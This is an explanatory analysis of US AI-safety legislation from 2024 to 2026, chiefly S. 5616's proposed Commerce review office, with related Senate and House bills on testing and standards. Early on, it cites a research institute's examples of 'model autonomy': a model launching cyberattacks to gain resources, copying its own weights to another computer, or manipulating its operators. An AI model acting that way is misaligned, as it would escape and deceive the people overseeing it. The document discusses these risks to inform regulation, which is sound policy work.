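Few of the responses discussed where to house the regulator. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute took no position, asking only that the regulator have the authority to change the compute threshold quickly. It expected the threshold would need to fall, because better training methods were halving the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2024 would take an eighth as many two years later, well below the threshold. Like Altman, the institute would have preferred a threshold based on abilities.

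The institute mainly objected that the senators had covered only misuse by people. It wanted the framework to include "model autonomy", the risk that a system acts harmfully on its own even when its user means well. Its examples included a model that launches a cyberattack to get more resources, copies its own weights to another computer, or manipulates the people operating it. These things could happen during training or internal testing, so a single evaluation before release would come too late. The institute asked for evaluations throughout development, cybersecurity designed to prevent both the theft and the escape of a model, and external audits by the oversight body or another suitable organization.

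Under the outline, a company could have run a powerful model internally for months before any evaluation. Testing for autonomy as well would have made the evaluator's job much harder, as the institute acknowledged. Experts can test for misuse by listing the most dangerous tasks and checking whether a non-expert can perform them with the model. But testing for autonomy would require them to find everything a model can do, and no one had a reliable method for that.

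The medical imaging division of AdvaMed, a trade association for makers of medical devices, supported the framework. AdvaMed (2024) asked the senators to keep it limited to frontier models, saying that the AI in scanners and similar equipment did not pose comparable risks. The endorsement suggests that a narrow scope can win over an industry that might fight a broader bill, but it is little evidence that the licensing scheme was a good one, because AdvaMed's members would not have needed the licenses.

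Nicholas Reese, who teaches at New York University's Center for Global Affairs, told PYMNTS that Commerce and NIST were not set up as oversight agencies and that Congress would have to change their legal authority. He considered a new agency "an extreme step" that would add a layer of approval for AI used by the military and the intelligence agencies. He suggested housing oversight in the Department of Homeland Security office that works to counter weapons of mass destruction.

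Reese was right about NIST, but he did not mention BIS, which has experience with licenses. His alternative would also have needed a new law, and it would have covered only part of the problem because cyberattacks are outside that office's field. His worry about the military depends on whether a model built for the government's own use would count as released, which the outline does not specify.

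IBM, which had opposed licensing since the 2023 hearings, objected to the whole approach. Its vice president for government affairs, Chris Padilla, told reporters in June that the government should hold developers and users legally liable for harm instead of licensing models, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). He also argued that many developers examining an open model could spot dangers better than a single company inspecting its own product. Liability is a weaker remedy for the dangers in this framework than for most others, because the damages from a biological attack could exceed what any company can pay.

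### What the working group did with it

The letter was addressed to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, and to Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. The four had hosted nine closed-door forums with more than 150 experts the previous autumn and were about to publish their conclusions. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as the roadmap, came out on 15 May, two days before comments on the Romney framework were due.

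The roadmap recommended neither a license for frontier models nor an agency to oversee them. The working group wrote that companies should test their systems in detail and should not release any that fail to meet industry standards, but it proposed no law requiring this. It asked the Senate's committees to work out what circumstances "would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation". The four senators had already proposed that such a requirement apply to any general-purpose model above 10^26 operations. The working group mentioned computing power as one of several possible criteria but preferred to focus on what a system can do, with substitute measures where tests fall short.

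The working group referred some of the senators' other concerns to the committees as questions. It asked them to study the difference between open and closed release and to consider when export controls should apply to powerful AI systems. It also wanted a way to decide when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, and pointed to the Energy Department's treatment of restricted data as an example. It was much more definite about money, calling for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defense. It also supported funding for NIST's testing work, the AI Safety Institute, BIS and test facilities at the National Nuclear Security Administration. Both candidate departments would have gained resources for the job but no new power over developers.

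The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *All-In on AI* (2024), read the roadmap as a decision to rely on existing law and fill its gaps instead of adopting broad new national rules. Roll Call reported that the roadmap and its accompanying material mentioned existential risks only once. That is a little harsh, since the introduction refers to "potential doomsday scenarios" and a later passage asks committees to assess the risks of artificial general intelligence. But the working group, which had formed because AI did not fit within any one committee's jurisdiction, did leave the hard decisions to the committees.

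The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, feared that this would delay legislation until it was too late. Its *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap*, published in June 2024, called for licenses and for independent auditors who could forbid a release. It also proposed a lower and broader threshold than the four senators had. A model would need a license if it passed any one of several marks, such as 10^25 operations, 100 billion parameters or a certain score on a test of abilities.

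The institute combined several of the senators' options for where to house AI oversight. It proposed that Congress create a central AI authority, but start it inside the Department of Energy or the Department of Commerce to avoid the delay and administrative strain of building an agency from scratch. It did not say which department it preferred. The precedent was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which began as a directorate of the Department of Homeland Security and later gained more operational independence. The new authority would regulate the most advanced general-purpose systems and advise other agencies on AI in their own fields.

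Romney told Roll Call in June that his proposal was unlikely to pass that year, "because we move as slow as molasses", particularly before an election. Hassan later joined the four senators, and by the time they introduced a bill that December, they had chosen a new office inside the Department of Commerce, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office.

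## How would the Commerce review office in the 2024 bill have worked?

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), S. 5616, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce with the power to forbid the release of a frontier model. Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, eight months after the framework it grew out of. Developers would have notified the office before releasing a model, and the office could have taken up to 90 days to review it and decide whether to forbid the release. If the office did nothing, the developer could have released the model without its permission.

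The office would have dealt with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. The senators had left radiological weapons out of their April framework but added them to the bill. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), had also asked them to cover the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems, but they did not. The office could not have required tests for anything beyond the five threats, so a model that ignored its operators' instructions would have concerned it only if the model also posed one of those threats, for instance by being able to carry out a cyberattack. MacKenzie therefore overstated the bill's scope in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, by describing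 it as a safeguard against both misuse and "misalignment".

### Who would have run the office

The Secretary of Commerce would have had 180 days to set up the office. An Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would have led it. The under secretary would have needed experience in national security, but not necessarily in AI. The staff were supposed to provide the technical knowledge, with expertise between them in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The list omits chemistry, which is strange for an office that would have judged chemical weapons risks, though the under secretary could have added other fields.

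The under secretary could have hired up to 50 staff outside Title 5, the part of federal law that contains the civil service rules. These staff could have been paid more than the normal government scale allows and dismissed more easily. This would have partly addressed a problem Richard Blumenthal had raised in 2023, that a regulator would need scientists as good as the companies'. *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, says the office would have "a team of 50 technical experts". But 50 was the maximum for these special hires, not the size of the team, and the under secretary could also have hired people under the ordinary rules.

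Eight agencies would each have had to lend the office at least one employee for at least a year. Two of them, NIST and BIS, were already part of Commerce. The others were the Department of Energy and its National Nuclear Security Administration, the Department of Homeland Security and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Department of Health and Human Services, and the National Security Agency. These agencies would also have helped design the test for new models, and the under secretary could have called on them during a review.

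This borrows from another of the framework's four options, an interagency body modeled on CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investments. In a summary published by the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, the sponsors promised "pre-deployment evaluations similar to CFIUS". MeriTalk reported the comparison as part of the bill, but the bill's text never mentions CFIUS. In both processes, a company files a notice and several agencies look for dangers to national security within a set time. CFIUS can approve a deal on conditions, but the new office could only have forbidden a release or allowed it. The under secretary alone would have made that decision, without a vote of the other agencies.

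The bill would have authorized $50 million for the office, but it does not specify whether that was for one year or several. Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate spending law. By comparison, the House discussion draft of June 2026 would give CAISI $300 million over three years to evaluate frontier models, according to Gizmodo.

The office would have been less politically independent than the independent body that Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted. The bill does not restrict the President's power to fire the under secretary, and developers could have appealed her decisions to the Secretary of Commerce, who is also a presidential appointee. The bill adds no conflict-of-interest rules beyond those that already apply to federal employees.

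### From the developer's test to the government's veto

The bill would have applied to models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, were "accessible to users in the United States", and were either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. Only Congress could have changed this definition, by passing another law. At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce would have sent Congress any recommended changes, based on what models could do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had asked for a regulator that could move the threshold quickly.

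Within a year of the law's passage, the office would have had to design an evaluation for developers to run, write the rubrics for grading it, and issue regulations to put the review process into effect.

The developer would run the evaluation itself, an arrangement the sponsors called a "take-home test". It would then notify the office in writing that it wanted to release the model, and would submit its results. The office would grade the results with its rubrics and could demand any additional materials it needed. The bill gives the office no express right to run its own tests, although MacKenzie wrote that the office would "evaluate and test" models. The power to demand materials might have covered access to the model, though a developer could have disputed that.

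Letting a company test its own model saves the government money and spares the company from handing over its weights, but it also lets the company decide how hard to try. To find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, testers have to rephrase questions, combine the model with other software, or remove its tendency to refuse. Half-hearted testing produces reassuring results, and an office that sees only the results may not notice. The rubrics could have required proof of effort, such as records of what the testers tried.

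The evaluation would have had to measure how much the model adds to a "baseline risk", which the bill defines as a person's ability to create one of the five threats without access to a covered frontier model. Suppose that 5 out of 100 volunteers can complete a dangerous planning task with a search engine and smaller AI models, and that 20 can do it with the new model before the developer adds any safeguards. The model adds 15 successes per 100 people. If the safeguards reduce the number to 6, the office would have to decide whether one extra success is tolerable, and whether a determined user could bypass the safeguards and restore the other 14.

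The bill doesn't set a number for any of this. It also doesn't specify whether the "person" in the definition is a novice or a trained biologist, which could change the result. A model that explains basic laboratory work helps a novice a lot but a biologist hardly at all, while one that solves difficult research problems might do the opposite. The under secretary would have had to choose one group or measure the effect on both.

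The baseline would have treated any model below the 10^26 threshold as already available, so as smaller models improved, a new frontier model would have seemed to add less danger. Other frontier models would not have counted, even if anyone could download them, so a company could not have defended its new model by showing that it was no more dangerous than a rival's. Drafters had reason to want this rule, since otherwise each risky release would justify the next, but it could also have led the office to forbid a model that added nothing to the danger the public already faced.

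The office would not have had to review every model. After receiving a notice, the under secretary "may initiate" a review, so she could have ignored a modest update and concentrated on a model with new abilities. A review could last no more than 90 days from the day she accepted the notice. The bill doesn't define acceptance, which might have let the office delay the start by treating a notice as incomplete. The June 2026 executive order calls for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

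If the review found that the developer had not done enough to reduce one of the five risks, the under secretary could have forbidden the release. This decision too was discretionary, since the bill's wording was "may prohibit". She would have had to notify the company within five days of finishing the review and explain any prohibition, with technical feedback where she thought it useful. The review would also have checked whether the company was following the rest of the law, but a violation there could have led only to a fine or a lawsuit, not a prohibition.

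A developer whose model failed the review could fix the model and request another review, which the office would have to prioritize and finish within 90 days. The developer could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 90 days to confirm or change the decision. Two full reviews and an appeal could take 280 days, or about nine months, with 95 days for each review, including five for notice, and 90 for the appeal. The bill has no provision on court appeals, so a company that wanted to sue would have had to rely on general administrative law.

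Under the bill, anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years. The office would have fined violators of any other part of the law or its regulations up to $1 million a day, with no minimum. The Attorney General could also have asked a federal court to enforce the law. A company that submitted its test results late would have risked only the fine and a court order, although FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported more broadly that developers who failed to comply would face criminal and civil penalties.

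### What changed from the framework

The senators kept the framework's threshold and its narrow focus on extreme risks, but they changed most of the controls.

| | Framework, April 2024 | S. 5616, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Developer notifies the oversight body | No separate notice |
| During training | Safeguards and cybersecurity | Safeguards and cybersecurity, with reports to the office |
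| Chip sellers and cloud providers | Report large purchases or use, and vet customers | Check foreign customers and report risky ones |
| Before release | Developer needs a license | Developer submits test results and notice; office may forbid release |
| Limited release | Tiers, from vetted customers to open weights | No tiers |

The change from a license to a veto matters most when the government is slow or short of staff, because a licensing scheme would then delay every release, while S. 5616 would have allowed releases to go ahead. That suits a sponsor who is worried about slowing American companies, but it makes safety depend on whether the office has enough staff and is willing to open reviews.

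The sponsors advertised a "presumption of approval", and FedScoop and the Center for AI Policy repeated the phrase, but it does not appear in the bill. In practice, developers would have had something similar, because they could release anything the office didn't forbid, but the bill left the under secretary to judge whether the evidence of danger justified forbidding a release. A legal presumption would have required her, and any court that later heard the case, to allow the release unless that evidence was strong enough to overcome the presumption.

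Dropping the tiers made the veto less precise. The bill treats any access outside the developer's custody as deployment, including the release of an open model, and gives the under secretary no express power to allow one kind and forbid another. She might have done this informally by saying in her feedback that she would accept a narrower release. The Secretary had slightly more flexibility on appeal, since he could "change" a decision as he saw fit. Still, an official who can only allow all deployment or forbid it may hesitate to forbid a model that would be safe in a few hospitals or laboratories.

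The bill dropped the notice before training without explanation, but kept the developer's duties during training. Developers would have had to follow the office's standards for red-teaming and reducing the five risks, including when they selected and processed training data. They would also have had to protect their weights under cybersecurity standards from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and report to the office on both. These reports could have revealed a model months before its release, but their timing would have depended on procedures the office had yet to write.

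The bill is stricter on red-teaming than its sponsors' summary suggests. The summary describes efforts to "help" developers identify best practices, but the bill calls for "required standards" and allows fines for ignoring them. The bill is less strict than the sponsors suggest about working with the AI Safety Institute. They listed collaboration with the institute among the office's tasks, but the bill leaves this up to NIST, which "may" provide advice and technical help through the institute.

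The bill also defines a developer to include anyone who fine-tunes a covered model. Suppose a small company downloaded an open model that had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, gave it a little extra training on legal documents, and wanted to sell the result. The company would apparently have had to run the government's evaluation, even though it had used only a tiny fraction of that computing power. One reason to include such companies is that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. But the bill has no exemption or lighter procedure for them, even though it declares that new rules should not "bar new entrants".

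### Data centers and foreign customers

Owners of the largest data centers would have had to report their locations and the owners' names to the office. The duty applied to a set of machines in one place with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, the figure from President Biden's executive order. As under the order, such a center would need about 11.6 days at full use to reach the model threshold. At a more realistic 40 percent, it would need longer:

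10^26 operations ÷ (0.4 × 10^20 operations per second) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

The center could therefore complete three training runs of that size, one after another, while the office spent 90 days reviewing a single model.

A center half as powerful would not have had to report, even though at 40 percent use it could train a covered model in about 58 days. A developer could also split a training run between two smaller sites. Even with a complete list of large data centers, the office would have known only where someone could train a frontier model, because owners and operators would not have had to report what was running there. The bill also did not require them to report how powerful each cluster was, as the executive order had.

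Cloud providers and sellers of advanced chips, or of computers containing them, would have had to follow know-your-customer standards when dealing with foreigners. The bill identified the chips by their numbers on the export control list. Companies would have had to record the customer's name, its internet address where relevant, where it would use the product, and who ultimately owned the business. They would also have had to keep these records, protect private information, and report customers or transactions that might threaten national security. BIS would have helped decide what other information to collect.

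These checks would not have covered American customers, whom the bill defines broadly to include any company organized under American law and anyone in the United States. A foreign company could have rented computing power through an American subsidiary without triggering the checks, unless the office could reach it through other powers. The framework's reports would have covered domestic customers too. Without those reports or notice before training, the office would have depended more on what developers chose to tell it.

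### Gaps in the procedure

The most practical gap in the bill is that it has no express rule against releasing a model during the 90-day review. Release is illegal once the under secretary has forbidden it, but a company could have run the evaluation, sent in the results, and released the model the next morning. A later prohibition might still have cut off access to a model behind a website, but it would have come too late for open weights, which could already have been downloaded.

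The sponsors clearly expected developers to wait. They called the process a pre-deployment review and described "a 90-day window", which FedScoop took to mean that developers would have to give the office that time. The Secretary could have made waiting mandatory, since Section 8(e) allows regulations that set timelines for developers' duties. A rule requiring notice at least 95 days before release would have covered the review and the five days for announcing its result. But the section uses "may", so a Secretary who disliked the law could have chosen not to issue such a rule. Breaking the rule would have brought a fine but not prison, since the prison sentence applied only to models the office had already forbidden.

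The office could have forbidden a model only after a review, and a first review would have begun only when the developer gave notice. A company that skipped both the test and the notice would have broken the law and faced fines, but its executives could not have gone to prison for releasing a forbidden model, because the office could not have forbidden it. The Attorney General could still have gone to court, where a judge might have ordered the company to withdraw the model until it had run the test and given notice.

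A larger omission was the company's internal use of its own model. This was probably deliberate, since the framework had the same limit. "Deploy" means giving access outside the developer's custody, so a company could have used a powerful model indefinitely for its own research or to write its own software without a review. Its duties during training would have reduced the chance that someone stole the weights, and might have led it to find dangerous abilities early, but they would not have let the office stop it from using the model. Under the framework, the government would at least have known that such a model was coming, because the company would have had to give notice before training.

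The bill covered only models "accessible to users in the United States." Read literally, that condition could exclude any model that had not yet been released, which would defeat the purpose of a review before release. A court would probably have rejected that reading, especially because the bill's definition of a developer includes someone who is only taking steps to start a training run. But a company that never meant to release its model could have argued more plausibly that the model had no "users" in the ordinary sense, so even the security standards did not apply. Congress could have fixed this by covering models that a company had trained in the United States or planned to offer there.

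### Why Commerce?

The sponsors never publicly explained why they chose Commerce over the framework's other three options. The framework had noted only that the department could use NIST and BIS. In his statement on the bill, Moran mentioned feedback from the technology industry, the government and others, but did not say whether any of it concerned the choice of department. Reed said the office would help the country keep pace with technology and support innovation, which is a reason for creating the office more than for placing it in Commerce.

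The senators may have chosen Commerce because two of its agencies had roles in the bill, NIST in the testing standards and BIS in the customer checks. Commerce also already had the AI Safety Institute. Borrowing staff from the Energy Department and its nuclear security agency would have brought in some of Energy's expertise without putting Energy in charge. A department that promotes American business also suited a bill with "American Dominance" in its title, although that may have been a matter of presentation.

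The senators proposed a separate office with its own legal powers and left NIST to give advice. This answered an objection to the framework from Nicholas Reese, who had told PYMNTS that Commerce and NIST were not set up as oversight agencies. NIST could have gone on working with companies voluntarily, but the new office would have had to build experience in policing them almost from nothing.

### Reception and end

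Groups that had wanted a law of this kind welcomed the bill. The Center for AI Policy claimed that it "buys us a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation", citing the review deadline, the fines and the possible jail time. The burden would probably have been small for a company whose model the office chose not to review, but it might have been larger for one that had to wait three months while competitors sold their products. The amount of security would have depended on a test that nobody had designed.

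Supporters knew the bill had come too late to pass. The Center for AI Policy called it a "blueprint for action in 2025", and Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "launchpad" for the next Congress. Romney hoped it would start a discussion about what Congress and "the incoming administration" should do. He had used nearly the same words about the framework in April, before Donald Trump won the election.

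The Senate referred S. 5616 to its Commerce Committee. The day before, that committee had sent the full Senate a lighter AI bill by John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, according to the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024). S. 5616 got no further. FYI's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), an entry in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, lists the bill's introduction as the only action. The Congress ended 15 days after the referral, and Romney retired from the Senate the same day. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) marks the bill as "now defunct".

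Reed, Moran, King and Hassan stayed in the Senate, but none of them appears to have reintroduced Romney's bill. By contrast, the offices of John Hickenlooper and Ben Ray Luján were promising to reintroduce their own stalled AI bills a week before Romney's came out, Axios (2024) reported. In February 2026, Todd Young and Maria Cantwell revived the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would authorize CAISI to develop voluntary standards with industry, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).

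## Which bills gave Commerce lighter duties, such as standards and voluntary testing?

On 31 July 2024, four and a half months before S. 5616 was introduced, the Senate Commerce Committee approved two bills that would have given the Commerce Department a role in AI without requiring a government review before each release. John Thune and Amy Klobuchar's bill would have made companies report on, and in some cases certify, AI systems they used for sensitive decisions. Maria Cantwell and Todd Young's bill would have established the AI Safety Institute by statute and offered developers voluntary testing. In September, a House committee approved a bill for a testing center at NIST. None of the three became law.

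### Reports and self-certification in the Thune-Klobuchar bill

Thune and Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), S. 3312, on 15 November 2023 with three more senators from each party. It has no compute threshold. It sorts AI systems by what people use them for, and in the version the committee approved it has two main categories:

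- A high-impact system decides, or largely replaces human judgment in deciding, whether someone gets housing, a job, credit, education, health care, government services or insurance.
- A critical-impact system collects or analyzes people's biometric data without their consent, helps run critical infrastructure such as electricity or water, or guides government action in criminal justice.

In both cases the use must also pose a significant risk to safety or violate people's rights.

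A simple scoring program that a landlord uses to reject tenants could have met the first definition, even if it was trained on a laptop. A general-purpose chatbot built with ten times the computing power of the 10^26 threshold would have met neither definition until somebody put it to a listed use. The main duties would then have fallen on the company using it, which the bill calls the deployer. IBM had asked for rules of this kind in 2023, and Mazie Hirono's objection about general-purpose models also applies to them. Neither category includes helping someone build a weapon, which was the sole concern of S. 5616.

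A company deploying a high-impact system would have had to send Commerce a report before putting the system into service and every year after that. The report would have covered the system's purpose and abilities and how the company managed its risks. A company that already followed another federal agency's rules on managing such risks would have counted as compliant. Companies could have left out trade secrets and confidential business information, which might have included much of what Commerce wanted to know.

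The bill would have required a company to assess the risks of a critical-impact system at least 30 days before release. The company would then have had up to 90 days to send Commerce a report on the assessment, so the report could have arrived two months after release. This timing would have had little effect on whether a system was released, because the bill expressly barred the Secretary of Commerce from blocking a system on the basis of the report.

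Commerce would also have written standards for testing critical-impact systems. It would first have had to appoint an advisory committee of up to 15 people from companies, universities, consumer groups and labor organizations. It would then have had to publish a three-year plan within a year of the law's passage. Each standard would have needed public comment and would normally have taken effect no sooner than 180 days after Commerce issued it. If the department had used the full year for its plan, the first standard could have bound companies about 18 months after the law passed, though probably later.

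Once a standard was in force, each company would have certified to Commerce that its own system complied. A company could not have done this if it would have found, using reasonable care, that the certificate was false. American carmakers certify their vehicles in much the same way, but their regulator can buy a car and test it. Commerce could not so easily have bought the software that helps run a power grid, so it would have depended on investigations and on people reporting violations. The committee's senators may have seen this weakness. They changed the heading "Self-certification of compliance" to "Certification of compliance" and told Commerce to plan a way of determining whether companies complied, but companies would still have certified their own systems.

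Commerce could have fined a company up to $300,000 or twice the value of the AI product involved, whichever was greater. The Secretary could also have forbidden a company to deploy the system, but only as a punishment for intentional violations. The Secretary could therefore have banned a fairly safe system because its owner refused to file reports, but could not have used this power to stop a company that had followed every rule from releasing a dangerous one.

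The certification duty applied only to nongovernmental organizations. A contractor that ran a facial recognition system for a city's police would have had to certify it, but a police department that ran its own would not.

Frontier developers' main duty would have been to give their business customers enough information to comply. This would have included the size and sources of the training data, the size and design of the model, its known or foreseeable risks, and a list of permitted and prohibited uses. Developers would not have sent this information to the government.

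In committee, the bill became stricter in some ways and weaker in others. As introduced, it defined a significant risk as a combination of severe, intense, probable and long-lasting harm. The revised text required only one of several such conditions, for example severe harm or a high probability of substantial harm. The original also let federal agencies refuse NIST's advice on overseeing AI in their own fields if they gave written reasons. The revised text required 14 departments to write oversight plans that followed NIST's guidelines. But the committee narrowed a duty to tell users about AI-generated content, so that it applied only to sites that mainly host what users post.

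The bill-tracking site LegiScan's page *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) lists the committee's approval in July 2024 but gives no vote count. Cantwell, the committee's chair, formally reported the bill to the full Senate on 18 December, 16 days before the Congress ended.

### A statute for the AI Safety Institute

Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, S. 4178, on 18 April 2024, two days after Mitt Romney and his colleagues published their framework. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, joined them. Commerce had created the AI Safety Institute under an executive order, and the bill would have required NIST by law to have one.

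The institute would have helped companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. It could have assessed systems itself, but only with information that was public or that companies chose to provide. It would also have worked on methods for detecting AI-generated content and protecting models from attack. The bill states that it gives NIST's director no new enforcement authority.

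Under a second part of the bill, Commerce and the Department of Energy would have run a program in which developers could volunteer foundation models for testing. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, so the term covers frontier models and many smaller ones. The wider testing effort would have given priority to autonomous cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, using classified facilities at the national laboratories if necessary. S. 5616 later covered the same threats. Under S. 4178, though, a developer could have released a model after an alarming result or never submitted it for testing.

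An AI testing body in Commerce would still have needed the Department of Energy's laboratories and supercomputers. The drafters took care to keep the two departments' budgets separate, so Commerce could not have spent Energy's money and would normally have had to reimburse Energy for using its facilities.

The bill would also have let a developer decide which of its material was confidential, and only the developer and NIST could then have seen that material. This would have made it easier for companies to share sensitive information. But Energy was supposed to help run the program, and the rule, read literally, would have kept Energy's weapons experts from seeing documents they might need to judge a nuclear risk.

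The committee removed some of the bill's public benefit. The original called for tests of accuracy, effectiveness and bias, and allowed public reports on the findings. The approved version dropped this list and mentions only the release of aggregated information that identifies nobody, so a hospital choosing between two models might never have learned how either performed. But the committee also extended the program to robots and software agents built on foundation models.

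MeriTalk reported that the committee approved the bill by voice vote, in which members call out yes or no without a count. LegiScan's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists the date as 31 July. Cantwell reported the bill to the Senate on the same December day as Thune's.

### The House bill

The *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (H.R. 9497) would have created a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability at NIST to improve the science of measuring whether AI systems are reliable, secure and safe. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it on 9 September 2024 with Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Science Committee. The committee approved it by voice vote two days later, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science Space and Technology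 Committee*.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) put the center's authorized funding at $10 million, a fifth of what S. 5616 would have authorized for its review office. The bill would also have extended by two years, to 2029, NIST's power to hire experts outside the normal process. Its standards would have been voluntary, and the center would have closed after six years unless Congress renewed it, according to Modern Action's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, a summary for people who want to write to their representatives.

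The two chambers would still have had to agree on one text. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) notes that the Senate version required "the Director" to establish the institute without specifying which director. The term presumably meant the director of NIST, but elsewhere in the bill it referred to the head of the National Science Foundation. Staff could have fixed this quickly. The lack of time was a bigger problem, since the budget office did not send its estimate for the House bill until 18 December, three months after the committee vote.

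### Why sponsors and companies supported voluntary work

The sponsors of S. 4178 talked mostly about partnership and competition. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, Young argued that voluntary standards would create "a fertile environment for AI innovation while accounting for potential risks". Hickenlooper wanted the institute to develop research and standards while keeping the country's lead. Cantwell pointed out that the institute was already writing voluntary guidelines and tests, so the bill would confirm existing work. Blackburn mentioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in her state, and the bill's plan to identify regulations that hold back AI.

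None of them compared voluntary testing with licensing. Their statements show that they wanted the institute, but not that they had considered and rejected a mandatory review.

More than 45 technology companies, other organizations and AI safety advocates urged Congress to pass the Senate bill that week. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, among the House bill's endorsers, but doesn't give their reasons. The bill probably appeals to developers because it would give them access to government weapons expertise that they can't easily hire, and a bad test result couldn't delay their products.

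But supporters of voluntary testing may also favor something stricter. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy are on the same list, and both welcomed S. 5616 three months later. OpenAI's chief executive had asked the Senate for licensing in 2023. For supporters like these, a center at NIST may have been a first step, since even a licensing body would need people who could test models.

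### Ted Cruz and the defense bill

By late 2024 the Senate had little time for separate AI bills. The sponsors of S. 4178 hoped to attach it to legislation that Congress had to pass, for which the usual choice is the annual defense policy bill. Attaching a bill avoids a separate debate, but a few determined senators can often block a provision because the leaders don't want to endanger the larger bill. Axios reported that S. 4178 was left out amid pushback from a few Senate Republicans, including Ted Cruz.

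Axios did not report what Cruz and the others objected to. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick voiced a worry about censorship when he renamed the institute in 2025. Cruz may have shared that worry, but Lutnick's words are not evidence that Cruz did.

The sponsors could reassure anyone who feared regulation that the bill gave NIST no new enforcement power. But voluntary standards can become part of legal requirements, as they would have under the Thune-Klobuchar bill. It would have required companies with high-impact systems to consider the best practices in NIST's voluntary guide to managing AI risks. This duty was mild, but a company that ignored the guide would have broken the law.

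Young and Cantwell revived their bill in February 2026. By then the institute had become CAISI, and Cruz chaired the committee that would have to take up the bill. The new version keeps the plans for test facilities with the national laboratories, prize competitions and an international alliance on standards. Young adjusted his language to the new administration, saying he wanted AI to reflect "American values" instead of "our democratic values", his phrase in 2024.

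In the House, debate shifted from whether the center should have a statute to how much it should cost. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, which would write CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Members added work on standards for AI agents, methods for understanding how models reach their answers, and trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves.

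The bill would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, twice the maximum Congress had provided for 2026. Obernolte called his own figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, as in the draft he and Lori Trahan had released that month. He also proposed lifting the cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. Roll Call reported that he withdrew both amendments, saying that nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money, but not in a way that would "undermine future progress on the bill", and leaving the amount unsettled made a unanimous vote easier to get.

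### Did these bills advance because they required less?

The lighter bills of 2023 and 2024 all won a committee's approval, and S. 5616 did not.

| Bill | Introduced | Committee approval | What a frontier developer would have had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3312 | 15 November 2023 | 31 July 2024 | Inform customers who put its model to a listed use |
| S. 4178 | 18 April 2024 | 31 July 2024 | Nothing |
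| H.R. 9497 | 9 September 2024 | 11 September 2024 | Nothing |
| S. 5616 | 19 December 2024 | None | Test the model, notify the government and obey a prohibition |

Comparing these proposals is a poor test of whether senators will approve an AI bill if it leaves developers alone, because S. 5616 had only 15 days, over Christmas, while S. 4178 had more than three months before its committee vote and S. 3312 had more than eight. The two licensing frameworks were outlines, not bills. The lighter bills also had better-placed sponsors. Cantwell chaired the committee that approved her own bill, and Lucas and Lofgren led the committee that approved theirs in two days.

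The same committee approved S. 3312 on the same day as the voluntary bill, although S. 3312 included mandatory reports, fines and a possible ban. Members were evidently willing to regulate some companies. But most of those duties would have fallen on businesses using AI, and the bill ruled out a veto based on their risk reports.

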